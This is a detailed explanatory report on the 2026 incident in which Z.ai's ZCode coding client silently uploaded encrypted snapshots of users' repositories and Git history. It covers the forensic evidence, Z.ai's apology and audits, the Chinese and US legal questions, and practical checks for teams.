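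3. **Compression.** ZCode packed the project into one compressed file, leaving out `node_modules` (the folder for downloaded JavaScript libraries) and a few others.
4. **Encryption.** It encrypted the file on the user's computer.
5. **Transfer.** It sent the result directly to Alibaba Cloud, bypassing Z.ai's own servers.
6. **Registration.** Alibaba's storage service notified Z.ai's server, which recorded that the snapshot had arrived.

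Because of the direct transfer, someone who monitored only the traffic to Z.ai's own address would have missed the archive itself.

One of ferstar's session logs contained 62 snapshot events. With one before each prompt and another after each task, about 31 prompts would produce that many. Not every event necessarily led to another full upload, since ZCode recorded the last snapshot the server had accepted and could have skipped a project that hadn't changed.

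The accounts differ slightly on the second trigger. Tokenstead's *ZCode uploads your git history; Z.ai holds the only key* describes it as the completion of a task, while 虎嗅网 links it to a job named `repo-wiki-update`. Z.ai later attributed the uploads to Repo Wiki, a ZCode feature that wrote a guide to a codebase. Both accounts could be right if ZCode updated the guide after each task. But the first trigger, an ordinary prompt, didn't depend on the user asking for a guide.

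All cloud-based coding agents send some code to a server. 虎嗅网 says that Cursor uploads a project's files when it first builds a search index, but that the checkpoints it uses to undo an agent's changes stay on the user's computer. Uploading the whole repository with its history seems to be much less common. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), the research group cereblab found in July that xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, did this. Claude Code and Codex sent no such archive in the same comparison.

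### Why only Z.ai could open the archive

ZCode generated a random key and used it to encrypt the archive with AES-256, a standard method that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. It then encrypted that key with a second method, RSA, using the public key from Z.ai's server.

RSA keys come in pairs. Anyone with the public key can encrypt data, but decrypting it takes the matching private key, which Z.ai kept. The archive on ferstar's disk was locked with a separate key, and that key was itself encrypted so that only Z.ai could recover it. Ferstar tried every private key on his computer, and none worked.

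The two layers of encryption are normal because, with a 2,048-bit key, a common size, this form of RSA can encrypt at most 190 bytes at a time. That is enough for a 32-byte AES key but far too little for a 313 MB archive.

ferstar argued that a key only the server can use has one purpose, which is to let the server read the code whenever it wants. The design does show that Z.ai intended its servers to be able to open the snapshots. But it's weak evidence of a bad motive, because any service that processes private files in the cloud has to be able to read them, and the encryption also protects them from other people with access to the storage.

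His stronger argument is that the keys could have stayed on the user's computer if the snapshots were only for undoing changes. ZCode could still have restored a project by having the server decrypt it and send it back, but that would be a roundabout way to undo an edit.

### What the archive contained

ZCode left an unencrypted list of the packed files on the disk, so ferstar could see what was in the snapshot without opening it. The list included 42,411 files.

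| Part of the project | Size | Share | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.git/lfs` | 196.1 MB | 56.8% | Local copies of large files, such as images |
| `.git/objects` | 102.2 MB | 29.6% | Saved versions of the project's files |
| `.git/logs` | 0.6 MB | 0.2% | A record of local Git operations |
| Source code and documents | 46.2 MB | 13.4% | The project's current files |

The `.git` folder made up 86.6 per cent of the snapshot. The percentages are by size, not number of files. The four parts add up to 345.1 MB, close to the 345.5 MB in the status file, so the list almost certainly describes the same archive.

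Nearly two thirds of the `.git` folder consisted of large files, some of which the project may still have been using, so 86.6 per cent may overstate the share of old code. The current source code was a small share of the total but probably the most valuable part to a competitor.

ZCode compressed the 345 MB by only about 9 per cent. This makes sense because Git history and formats such as JPEG and MP4 are already compressed. The source code was probably the only large part that could still shrink much.

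The rest of the `.git` folder can be sensitive in less obvious ways. DoNews lists internal server names, the names of branches the developer never shared, and records of discarded work. A branch named after an unannounced product could reveal a company's plans even if it contained almost no code.

The snapshots also included files from outside the project. *ZCode lädt Git-Historie heimlich hoch* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a second file list covering ZCode's global settings, skills and instruction files such as AGENTS.md. A developer who had written company rules into the global AGENTS.md could have uploaded them with an unrelated project.

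### How a deleted password survives

Suppose a developer saved a file named config.py in 2021 with the line `DB_PASSWORD = "heron-4471"`. A week later she noticed the mistake, deleted the line and committed the new version. The password no longer appears in config.py, and a text search of the current files won't find it.

Git keeps every committed version of a file, so the first version is still in the 2021 commit. Someone with a copy of the `.git` folder can find it without knowing the password or the year. They can run `git log -S "DB_PASSWORD"` to list the commits that added and removed the line, then use `git show` to print the old file.

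A snapshot made in September 2026 would therefore have included a password deleted from the current files five years earlier. If the company has changed it since, the old one is probably harmless. But people who think they've deleted a password may see no reason to change it.

Git can rewrite the history to remove the old version, but its local record of operations normally keeps discarded commits recoverable for at least 30 days. ZCode packed that record too.

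### Two switches that didn't stop the uploads

Switching off the two settings that looked as if they might prevent uploads did not stop ZCode from packing the project and trying to upload it. "Optimize Experience" controlled only whether Z.ai could use the data to train its models, and "Repo Snapshot Indexing" controlled only whether Z.ai's server built a search index from a snapshot it had already received.

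ferstar worked this out by comparing the settings with the code. The snapshot component didn't check either setting before it started. The name of the second switch was particularly misleading, since most people would expect turning off "Repo Snapshot Indexing" to stop the snapshots.

ZCode's privacy policy covered text, files and code that users submit in conversations but didn't mention packaging whole repositories by default, according to Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026). Opening a folder in ZCode might count as submitting its current files, but it's much harder to argue that it counts as submitting every version since the project began.

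### Which uploads reached the server

ferstar's 313 MB archive did not reach the server. The status file in his original post records 564 failures and describes the archive as still waiting to be sent. 虎嗅网 adds that his router and traffic logs confirmed that the data never left his local network. The attempts failed because the archive exceeded the size limit, according to SecurityLab's *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* (2026).

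The traffic logs matter because a failed upload can still send part of a file. If ZCode had sent the whole archive each time before the server rejected it, 564 attempts would have sent about 177 GB. ZCode probably checked the archive against the size limit first and stopped before sending it.

Much of the confusion comes from headlines and summaries. The summary of *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) says that ZCode uploaded the 313 MB snapshot, but the article itself says that this upload had failed 564 times and that a smaller file had gone through. ferstar's title refers to uploading "your entire Git history", which is what ZCode was built to do rather than what happened to his commercial project.

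The smaller file came from a public repository with 538 files and was only about 15 KB after compression and encryption. That is roughly 28 bytes per file, too little for the full contents of an ordinary project, so it may have contained only the changes since an earlier snapshot. The file is good evidence that the upload system worked, but on its own it doesn't show that a complete Git history reached the server.

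Other users' evidence fills much of that gap.

| Who reported it | Snapshots on the computer | Uploads accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ferstar | A 313 MB commercial project and a small public repository | The public repository only |
| Zuixi, a developer | Snapshots on two test machines | At least one on each machine |
| Maintainer of ZCode WebUI, a community project | Snapshot files for 12 workspaces | 10 |
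| A user in Z.ai's feedback forum on GitHub | Snapshots with the full `.git` folder | Some, with no number given |
| Feng Ruohang, a blogger | Not stated | At least three files |

Zuixi's replication, published as zcode-upload-forensics, is the most useful of these because it shows how to recognise a successful upload. ZCode wrote a field named `lastAcceptedManifestHash` to its status file only after the server returned a success code. Cornelißen reports that this field showed a completed upload on both of Zuixi's machines. "Repo Snapshot Indexing" was off on one of them. The user in the GitHub forum reported the same thing, so a quirk of one computer is an unlikely explanation.

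Zuixi also found that the evidence could disappear. On one machine, ZCode's checkpoints folder was empty two minutes after the application closed. Even while ZCode was running, an empty pending folder could mean that the upload had succeeded. Users who found these folders empty therefore couldn't conclude that ZCode had sent nothing.

The ZCode WebUI maintainer found two encrypted files, totalling 177 MiB (about 186 MB), that the server hadn't acknowledged. At least one must have been 93 MB or more, so perhaps it was also over the limit. If so, large projects were less likely to reach the server than small ones, but two files aren't enough to establish that.

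Some companies say their private code was affected. In 虎嗅网's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026), one company reported that ZCode had packaged and uploaded code and server credentials from projects involving nine private repositories. Another, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, counted six affected workspaces, the largest with 410 MB of data. According to the article, the extent of the uploads still needed checking.

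The 410 MB workspace may not have been uploaded. If ferstar's 313 MB archive was too big, this workspace could have passed the same limit only if it compressed much better than ferstar's, or if ZCode sent it in smaller parts. Chengming may still be right about the other five. A workspace counts as affected if ZCode made a snapshot of it, so each company would have to check separately whether the server accepted the snapshot.

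### Did anyone read the code?

None of this evidence shows that a person at Z.ai read anyone's code. The records on users' computers end when the server accepts the archive.

Z.ai's explanation suggests that its software opened some of the uploaded snapshots. The company said that it generated Repo Wiki pages in the cloud and that this could trigger an upload. The server would have to decrypt an encrypted snapshot to write a page from it. But that would be automatic processing, and it needn't have happened to every snapshot.

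Novaknown also quotes Z.ai's documentation as saying that `.git` folders never reach the model that writes the wiki. This could still be true, because the server could have removed the folders after ZCode uploaded them. If it is, most of ferstar's archive was useless for writing a wiki.

### Which versions uploaded snapshots, and since when?

ferstar examined version 3.12.3, which came out in mid-September. The ZCode WebUI maintainer had the same version of the visible application, with a background component numbered 3.11.2. The two parts may have separate version numbers, so this doesn't establish that ZCode 3.11.2 uploaded snapshots. When ferstar checked version 3.14.0, released on September 19, the upload code was gone.

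The 564 failures may have started before version 3.12.3. That would be the case if ZCode tried about every half hour, as it seems to have done after ferstar deleted the archive, because failing that often would have taken almost twelve days of running time. But if it tried again at every snapshot event, about nine sessions as busy as the one with 62 events would have been enough, and a heavy user could fit those into a few days.

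Z.ai has said only that the feature was on by default in the period after its launch. By September 20, it hadn't given a start date, a list of affected versions or the number of repositories its server had accepted. The source code it published the next day doesn't provide these details because, according to SecurityLab, the public repository contained version 3.14.0 with two commits and none of the old upload code.

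Anyone who has kept an old installer could unpack it the way ferstar did and check whether that version contains the upload code. Nobody seems to have published such a check, so version 3.12.3 is the only one that public evidence clearly ties to the uploads.

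## How did Z.ai respond, and what has been verified?

Z.ai apologised on the day ferstar published his findings and removed the upload feature the next day. On September 21, 2026, it released ZCode's source code and the results of two outside audits. The audits and a retest by ferstar are good evidence that version 3.14.0 no longer makes repository snapshots, but much weaker evidence about what happened to the code Z.ai had already received.

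### The apology

Z.ai posted its first statement in its official user group on September 18. 凤凰网科技 reported that evening that the company blamed a feature called repository indexing. Z.ai said the feature indexed a project on the user's own computer to support restoring checkpoints, rolling back versions and Repo Wiki. Z.ai generated the wiki pages in the cloud, which could trigger an upload of repository data. The company said it destroyed the data as soon as it had made the pages. The feature affected some users because it was on by default after launch, but Z.ai said it had fixed the problem.

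The company also promised to publish the source code and invite outside reviewers, and it gave every ZCode user one extra reset of the weekly allowance. At list prices, a week of the Coding Plan costs about $4 on Lite and $37 on Max, so the reset is little compensation for a company that has to replace all its passwords.

Stan pointed out that the statement describes a feature Z.ai built rather than a bug, and ZCode's release notes support this. According to DoNews, the notes for version 3.12.2, dated September 16, listed an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot uploads", and the line disappeared after the story broke. So at least some of Z.ai's developers knew about the uploads, which must have begun before that version. If there was an oversight, it was switching the feature on for everyone without telling them.

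### When did the uploads stop?

Z.ai said on September 18 that it had fixed the problem, but version 3.14.0, which removed Repo Wiki and the snapshot code, came out on September 19. ZCode needed permission from Z.ai's server before each upload, so the company could have stopped the uploads before the release by refusing permission. Z.ai hasn't said whether it did this.

Some developers claimed that ZCode was still uploading after the apology. Caijing's *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波* (2026) reports this as a complaint about uploads in the early hours of September 18. Chengming, the company with six affected workspaces, makes a similar point. Z.ai apologized later on September 18, so the observation isn't evidence that the fix failed, though it does confirm that version 3.12.3 uploaded data.

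ferstar later ran the new client and watched for the old behaviour. According to 氪研社's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026), he no longer saw it scan the whole repository, build an encrypted archive or upload one. His test is particularly useful because he had found the original problem and had no obvious reason to protect Z.ai.

### What the two audits found

After finishing its repairs, Z.ai invited two organisations to examine ZCode: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, and NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company. DoNews published Z.ai's statement of the results in full.

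| Auditor | Cloud storage | ZCode 3.14.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | No data in the Alibaba Cloud bucket named zcode-prod | Repo Wiki removed, and the process that made and uploaded snapshots disabled |
| NSFOCUS | The bucket and all objects in it deleted | Repo Wiki removed, and no remaining function found that could trigger a snapshot or send files out |

A bucket is a container for files in a cloud storage service. The two storage findings are compatible if CAICT looked at the empty bucket before Z.ai deleted it.

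The findings about the client are the more informative half because auditors can read a particular version's code, run it and see what it sends. ferstar's retest gave the same result. NSFOCUS's wording can't mean that ZCode sends no files anywhere, because the agent still has to send the code it reads to the model.

An empty bucket is much weaker evidence of what happened earlier. Suppose Z.ai's server had downloaded a customer's archive on September 10, decrypted it and saved a copy in another database. Z.ai could then have emptied the bucket on September 19, and CAICT would have found the same thing. There is no evidence that this happened, but the audit results can't rule it out. They mention only one bucket and don't cover backups, other storage or the wiki pages, which could describe a private project in some detail.

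An auditor investigating what happened before the repairs would need records from that period, such as logs of who downloaded files from the bucket and when the server used its decryption keys. Those logs may still exist, since companies often store them separately from the files. Deleting the bucket was a reasonable response to customers who wanted their code gone, but it removed the most direct evidence of what Z.ai had received.

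The public also has only Z.ai's short summary of each audit. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported on September 24 that neither the full reports nor any information about earlier access or decryption had been disclosed. Stan reports that Z.ai has promised a full assessment report, and TMTPost reports that it has promised monthly code audits. A monthly audit of the client would help with future versions, but it wouldn't settle what happened before September 19 unless it also covered the server's old records.

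### Did Z.ai keep the code?

Z.ai said on September 21 that it had retained none of the code and had never used it to train models. The audits support the claim about retention, but only for one storage bucket on the day the auditors looked. Nothing published so far tests the claim about training. An outsider would have difficulty testing that claim from the finished model alone, because a model can learn from code without reproducing recognisable pieces of it. Training records could provide better evidence, but Z.ai would have to let an auditor see them.

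Z.ai's account of deletion is also incomplete. The company said it destroyed each upload once it had made the wiki pages. But ZCode took a snapshot before every prompt, and it uploaded snapshots even when the user had switched off "Repo Snapshot Indexing". If the server never made a wiki from a snapshot, it is unclear what would have triggered the snapshot's deletion.

The other features named in the apology, such as rollback, raise a similar problem. A user couldn't roll a project back the next day from a cloud copy that Z.ai had destroyed at once, and rollback from files on the user's own computer wouldn't require ZCode to upload anything. Z.ai may have planned cloud rollback without finishing it, which would explain the design, but it hasn't said so.

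### Why did the snapshots include Git history?

Repo Wiki is a poor explanation for the Git history, because Z.ai's documentation, as DoNews noted, describes the wiki as ignoring `.git` folders.

A developer probably chose to include the `.git` folder rather than forgetting to exclude it. According to DoNews, ZCode applied its packing rules in order, and the rule that let `.git` through came before the ones that blocked key files and limited file sizes. As a result, the filters for secrets didn't protect secrets stored in the Git history.

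Zhang Bingsheng, a cybersecurity researcher at Zhejiang University, said in China Newsweek's *“发生得很突然”，机密信息被泄露？* (2026) that AI tools commonly upload Git history before changing code, so that users can undo a mistake. That is a plausible reason to upload the history, but the practice doesn't seem to be common, since Claude Code and Codex uploaded no such archive in cereblab's comparison.

### How many users were affected, and who could decrypt their code?

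Z.ai has described the people affected only as "some users". The number could be large, because the snapshot component needed only a valid login. According to a Soochow Securities research note cited by Caijing, ZCode's user count doubled between mid-August and mid-September, which would bring it to about two million. The number whose code reached the server could be far lower, because not all of them used an affected version on a real project, and some archives, like ferstar's, never left the user's computer.

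Z.ai should be able to give a more precise figure than "some". Its server registered every snapshot it accepted, so the company could count the accounts and tell each customer which projects it received, unless it has also deleted those records. This would help most corporate customers more than another general assurance, because they could decide which passwords to change first.

Z.ai also hasn't disclosed which staff or systems could use the private keys, or whether anyone did. It is therefore unclear whether only a server could decrypt files automatically or whether employees could also open any customer's project.

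### The published source code

Z.ai published ZCode on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026), the repository contains desktop, browser and terminal-agent components. The article also reports that Z.ai was about to offer a no-retention option for its model service, which is a separate matter from the snapshots.

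The release helps people check ZCode's current behavior but contains almost nothing about its earlier behavior. ferstar found only two commits in the repository. With the full history, anyone could have used `git log -S`, which finds commits that add or remove a given string, to see when Z.ai added the upload code and perhaps the reason its developers gave.

Companies often leave out the history when they publish a formerly private project, because it can contain old passwords, internal server names and employees' remarks. These were good reasons for Z.ai to leave out its history, and for its customers to want theirs kept private. Without releasing its history, Z.ai could have published the old snapshot component by itself or listed the versions that contained it.

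The published code may also be incomplete. Caijing reports that developers found ZCode wasn't fully open and that Z.ai kept a closed version alongside the open one. Users of the open version don't get the discounts and token offers, so most users have a reason to stay with the closed one.

A clean repository doesn't guarantee that the installer on Z.ai's website contains the same program. DoNews argued for reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source and check that the result exactly matches the official download. It also pointed out that publishing the client's code reveals nothing about the server, where Z.ai stored and decrypted the snapshots.

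Z.ai's response closely resembles xAI's after researchers caught Grok Build uploading whole repositories in July. Elon Musk promised to delete the data, and xAI published Grok Build under the same licence. Companies may be starting to publish the client as a standard response to this kind of incident, but the main unanswered questions concern the server.

### Versions after 3.14.0

The audits and ferstar's retest all cover version 3.14.0. Releasebot lists version 4.1.2 as current on December 1, and Z.ai released at least eight other versions in between. These changed a good deal of the application, including remote projects, browser control and how background agents work.

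Z.ai is unlikely to have quietly restored the uploads, given how many developers were watching. They seem more likely to return by accident, for instance if a new backup or synchronisation feature sent more of a project than its designers intended. The September checks cannot rule this out in later versions.

### Chengming's demand letter

On the evening of September 19, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, which develops office software for businesses, became the first business customer to publicly send Z.ai a formal letter. Chengming is very small. According to 红星资本局's *智谱ZCode“偷传用户代码”风波持续发酵，一企业发函要求作出12项答复* (2026), it was founded in April 2026 with registered capital of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and has one shareholder.

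The letter made 12 demands and set a deadline of October 10 for a written reply. As DoNews reported, Chengming wanted Z.ai to:

- delete its data, including backups, caches and anything derived from the data, and certify the deletion
- list everything it had processed, and disclose whether it had shared the data, trained on it or sent it abroad
- explain how it stored the private key, and hand over logs of every access, download and export
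- define what it meant by "destroyed"

Chengming reserved the right to claim damages, complain to regulators and sue. Most of these demands concern the server's past activity, which the audit results published two days later didn't cover.

Chengming said ZCode had uploaded 34,549 files from the six workspaces, about 425 MB, including source code, version history and configuration files. Chengming also told China Newsweek that it had never switched on the indexing feature and believed it was using a privacy mode. This fits ferstar's finding that the settings didn't control the uploads.

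The total may be too high, because the largest workspace accounted for 410 MB and may have been over the size limit. The other five came to about 15 MB, which can still hold a lot of source code and every password a small company has, so correcting the total wouldn't make the complaint trivial. Chengming said it had replaced all its credentials, which was sensible whichever figure is right.

When 红星资本局 asked Z.ai about the letter on September 20, a staff member said the information was untrue. Caixin also reported that Z.ai rejected Chengming's accusations. Z.ai doesn't appear to have specified which ones. It was almost certainly not denying the uploads themselves, since it had apologised for them two days earlier, but it may dispute the amount of data, the transfer abroad or the claim that the fix didn't work. Chengming said Z.ai had contacted it and the two were arranging to talk. Chengming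 had not yet received a written answer or proof of deletion.

### Personal data and trade secrets

DoNews set out the main legal questions, which fall under two Chinese laws. The Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to tell people in advance what it will collect (Article 17), to obtain informed consent where it relies on consent (Article 14), and to collect no more than it needs (Article 6). Uploading a whole repository in the background went beyond what ZCode's privacy policy described and seems hard to reconcile with Article 6.

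Source code isn't usually personal information, so Z.ai could argue that the law doesn't apply to most of what it received. Git history weakens this argument, because commits normally record the author's name and email address. A project may also contain customer records or test data copied from real people's information.

To transfer data abroad, a company must generally also pass a government security assessment, obtain a certification or sign a standard contract under Article 38. Article 39 requires it to name the foreign recipient and obtain separate consent. Chengming found that ZCode's network requests pointed to a company in Singapore, although its contract was with Z.ai's company in Beijing. ZCode's English privacy policy also describes Singapore as the usual place of processing.

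This is a good reason to ask where the snapshots went, but it doesn't prove that Chengming's snapshots left China. A Singapore company can own a web address that leads to a server in China, and the English policy may not apply to Chinese customers. The archives went directly to Alibaba's storage service, so the location of the bucket matters most. Z.ai's September 21 statement names the bucket but not the country where it is located.

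The second law is the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which protects trade secrets under Article 10. A company's private source code will often qualify as a trade secret. DoNews notes that an individual developer clicks "agree", but the code belongs to the employer or the employer's client, so the developer generally has no authority to give it away. An employer might therefore have a claim against both Z.ai and the employee who installed ZCode without permission.

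Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist quoted in China Newsweek's *明星公司，摊上事儿了* (2026), distinguishes between reading a codebase on the user's computer and uploading it to the cloud. A company might accept that the model sees a few files for a task without accepting that Z.ai receives the entire project and its history. Z.ai might reply that a company that lets an AI tool read its code has already chosen to share it, but this seems only partly convincing given that distinction.

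A claimant would also have to show what Z.ai received and, for damages, would probably have to show a loss. ZCode's status files can help show what Z.ai received. A loss is harder to show, because Chengming told China Newsweek that it had seen no harm so far. Its main burden was replacing credentials and reassuring its customers, who were pressing it for answers.

### Complaints and lost customers

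Nearly 400 developers had joined complaint groups by September 20, according to China Newsweek. Some wanted refunds, and others wanted to know whether their code had reached the server. The company with nine affected private repositories also sent Z.ai a letter. Its representative, whom 氪研社 calls Zhang Nan, rejected Z.ai's remedies and was considering a lawsuit in late September.

According to 快科技's *造谣踢到铁板上！智谱创始人唐杰亲自上小红书投诉网友造谣侵权* (2026), a screenshot shows Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, asking the social network Xiaohongshu to remove a post that joked about Z.ai "stealing code" and used an AI-altered picture of him. He had some grounds to object to the word "stealing", since there is no public evidence that Z.ai used customers' code for its own products. But complaining about a joke in the same week as the apology was unlikely to win back many developers.

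Some customers stopped using ZCode immediately. Caijing, citing the Economic Observer, reports that the founder of a company with a dozen or so employees banned all his staff from using ZCode after the news. He had made GLM the company's main model only in August. Another user reported that their company had blocked ZCode and, for a time, the cloud provider that received the uploads. These individual cases don't show how many of ZCode's users left.

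Investors were much less worried. Z.ai's shares fell more than 5 per cent at one point on September 21, the first trading day after the apology, but closed 1.8 per cent higher at HK$794, about 7 per cent above their close on the day before ferstar published his findings.

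## What should a team check before using ZCode on private code?

A team should first find out whether Z.ai's rules for individuals or for businesses cover its account, which isn't obvious. Z.ai may use an individual's prompts to improve its products, but it promises business customers that it won't store their content or train on it without permission.

### Z.ai's terms

A team should read both Z.ai's general policies and the separate terms and privacy policy for ZCode, which are linked from the product page, *ZCode*. Z.ai last updated its general *Privacy Policy* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and the latest version of its general *Terms of Use* (2026) appears to date from April 14, 2026.

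| | Individual users | Businesses and developers using the API |
|---|---|---|
| How long Z.ai keeps prompts | As long as the account exists, sometimes longer | Not stored |
| Use to improve Z.ai's models | Allowed | Only with explicit consent |
| Usual place of processing | Singapore | Singapore |
| Notice of government requests for data | Not promised | Promised, unless the law forbids it |

Z.ai also collects IP addresses, device identifiers and records of how people use its services. Its error logs can include any content present when something failed, so a crash could send Z.ai a piece of code. ZCode's crash reports became more complete in version 3.19.1, according to Releasebot, but it's unclear whether they include code.

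A developer who signs in to ZCode with an $18 Coding Plan could count as either an individual user or an API customer, because the requests go through an API but the account may be personal. It's worth getting Z.ai to confirm in writing which terms apply. Individuals give the company a permanent, irrevocable licence to use, modify and publish their content, while API customers grant only the rights Z.ai needs to run the service.

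Z.ai's terms limit its liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, where the law allows. At list prices, the limit is $108 for a Lite subscriber and $960 for a Max subscriber, far less than a serious leak would cost. The terms also require customers to guarantee that they have permission to submit the code, so a contractor should ask the client first.

Z.ai's written promise to API customers is stricter than Anthropic's standard terms. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Data policies* listed a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial users of Claude Code. Business customers can get zero retention, but Anthropic must enable it separately for each organisation, according to its *Zero data retention*. I would give this comparison limited weight because ZCode was uploading Git histories while Z.ai's current terms were already in force.

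### The no-retention option

On September 21, Z.ai announced that customers of its model service would soon be able to apply to have none of their data retained, TechNode reported. Two days later, *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo* (Smith, 2026) described the option as already added. A team that applies shouldn't assume the option is active until Z.ai confirms it. OpenAI's *Your data* describes a similar approval process, so having to apply isn't a bad sign in itself.

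With the option on, Z.ai uses the text of an ordinary model call only for that request and doesn't store it "statically". This presumably still allows the short-lived cache that makes long sessions cheaper. There are three exceptions:

- The Batch API takes many requests at once and runs them later, so Z.ai has to hold them in the meantime.
- The File API stores files that later requests can refer to.
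- Z.ai may keep some data for a set period for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons.

Z.ai offers this as an option even though its API terms already promise not to save content. The option may be meant for its Chinese platform, or the promise may have exceptions that the terms leave out. A team should ask Z.ai what it keeps by default and whether the option covers Coding Plan keys.

The option also applies only to the model service, so it wouldn't have stopped the September snapshots, which went straight to a storage bucket. ZCode has other features that can put data on a server, including conversation sharing and remote data sync. Teams that don't need them should leave them off.

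### Chinese law

China's Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. The National Intelligence Law also requires them to support intelligence work. Z.ai's Beijing company must follow both. Processing data in Singapore makes access less direct but may not prevent it if staff in Beijing can reach the servers.

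There is no public evidence that Chinese authorities have asked for ZCode users' code. US courts can also order American providers to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. A European company's choice therefore depends partly on which government's access would do more harm.

### The US Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that can't receive American goods, software or technology without a US government licence. The Commerce Department added Z.ai's Beijing company and several subsidiaries in January 2025. They are probably still listed, since no removal seems to have been announced, but a team should check the current list.

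The listing restricts what developers can send to Z.ai, but a developer in Germany or the United States can generally still subscribe to the Coding Plan or download GLM-5.2. Unpublished source code written in the United States normally falls under US export rules, even if it only runs an online shop, so sending it to a listed company can require a licence. Published open-source code is generally exempt, and code written elsewhere usually falls outside the rules unless it contains enough controlled American material.

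It is less clear whether a prompt sent to Z.ai's Singapore company counts as an export to a listed company. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then in November suspended that rule for a year. An American team should ask an export lawyer whether the rule now applies.

Z.ai's own terms are even stricter, barring users in the United States from submitting any software subject to the main US export regulations, protected health data, or certain financial data. Read literally, the export clause rules out almost all private American source code. Z.ai probably meant only code that needs an export licence, but a customer who relies on that reading takes a risk.

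The rules could also tighten quickly. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US panel had approved adding these companies to the list, but the government held off. In October, the United States ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products. China's commerce ministry condemned the order, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order is addressed to agencies, but federal contractors should check whether their contracts impose the same ban.

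### Three ways to run ZCode

| Arrangement | What leaves the machine | Cost | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCode with Z.ai's hosted model | Prompts, the files the agent reads and command output go to Z.ai | $18 to $160 a month per person, or about $3.50 per long session | Control over where the code goes |
| ZCode with another provider's model | The same material goes to that provider, and some account and usage data may go to Z.ai | About $1.70 to $9 per long session, depending on the model | The Coding Plan's low prices and some of Z.ai's tools |
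| Published client with GLM on the team's own hardware | No model traffic, though logins, updates, plugins and web searches may still use outside servers | Several chips costing thousands of dollars a month | GLM-5.4, for now, and the convenience of a hosted service |

The second arrangement still uses GLM. Concentrate AI lists DeepInfra, Novita and Microsoft's Azure Foundry as hosts that offer GLM models with no data retention. OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to hosts with such a policy, but it doesn't cover added tools such as web search. This is probably the best compromise for many teams, because it keeps the model ZCode is tuned for and sends the code to a company they may trust more.

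Z.ai hasn't published the weights for GLM-5.4, so any other company that offers the model must either have a private arrangement with Z.ai or forward requests to Z.ai. A team trying to avoid Z.ai's servers should ask the company which it does.

### The hardware GLM-5.2 needs

All 753 billion parameters in GLM-5.2's published files have to fit in memory, and the space they take depends on how many bits store each one. The examples below use Nvidia's H200 chip, which has 141 GB of memory.

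| Precision | Memory for the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,507 GB | Sixteen H200s (2,256 GB) |
| 8 bits | 753 GB | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| 4 bits | At least 377 GB | Four H200s (564 GB) |

Z.ai publishes an 8-bit version, which is the sensible starting point. Four-bit versions are cheaper to run but can make more mistakes.

The server also needs memory for each conversation. If GLM-5.2 stores 576 values per layer for each token, as DeepSeek's similar design does, a conversation that fills the million-token window takes about 94 GB at 16 bits per value. Eight H200s have about 375 GB left after loading the 8-bit weights, enough for perhaps three such conversations at once, or many shorter ones.

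Renting eight H200s continuously would cost about $17,500 a month, assuming $3 per chip per hour, which is enough to buy about 110 Max subscriptions. Self-hosting therefore makes sense mainly for privacy, though rented chips still put the code on another company's machines. A team that self-hosts should consider the stronger GLM-5.3 instead of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3-Flash needs less than half as much memory.

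### Checks in order

Smith recommends treating coding agents as privileged applications. A virtual machine or a separate user account keeps ZCode away from other projects and login keys. ZCode's permission modes don't provide this separation. The command `git clone --depth 1`, followed by the repository's web address, copies only the latest version of the project, so the copy leaves out passwords deleted years ago. It also leaves out the project's history, which occasionally makes a bug harder for ZCode to trace. The copy shouldn't contain passwords that are still in use.

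A team can **monitor outgoing traffic** with a firewall that reports connections by application. This shows where ZCode sends data, even though encryption hides the content. The addresses to look for are zcode.z.ai and Alibaba's storage servers, which ferstar identified in September. The destination is more useful than the volume, because a session that reads 10.9 million tokens could legitimately send about 44 MB, while the one upload ferstar confirmed was 15 KB. Running another provider's model during the test makes unexpected traffic to Z.ai easier to spot. A connection to Alibaba isn't proof of a snapshot, since other features may use the same storage.

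Anyone who used ZCode before version 3.14.0 should update it, quit it and **remove any old snapshots** from `~/.zcode/v2/checkpoints`. Before deleting anything, they should copy the small status files, which can show whether the server accepted an upload. Good records matter in a dispute. Smith reports that Chengming, the company that reported six affected workspaces, later withdrew its complaint, citing "wrong evidence". Deleting the archives prevents a later upload but doesn't remove copies that were already uploaded. ferstar also suggests locking the folder so that ZCode can't write to it, though this could interfere with features that still use it.

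**The team should replace exposed passwords and keys.** This is urgent for any project opened in an affected version while signed in, unless there is good evidence that the upload failed. An empty snapshot folder isn't good evidence. A scanner such as Gitleaks can search the whole Git history for credentials. The team should first replace the credentials for live databases and cloud accounts, then check the access logs for unfamiliar use. Keys saved in ZCode's global settings may need replacing too, since the snapshots included some of those files. A password removed from the Git history still needs to be changed, because it will keep working for anyone who has a copy.
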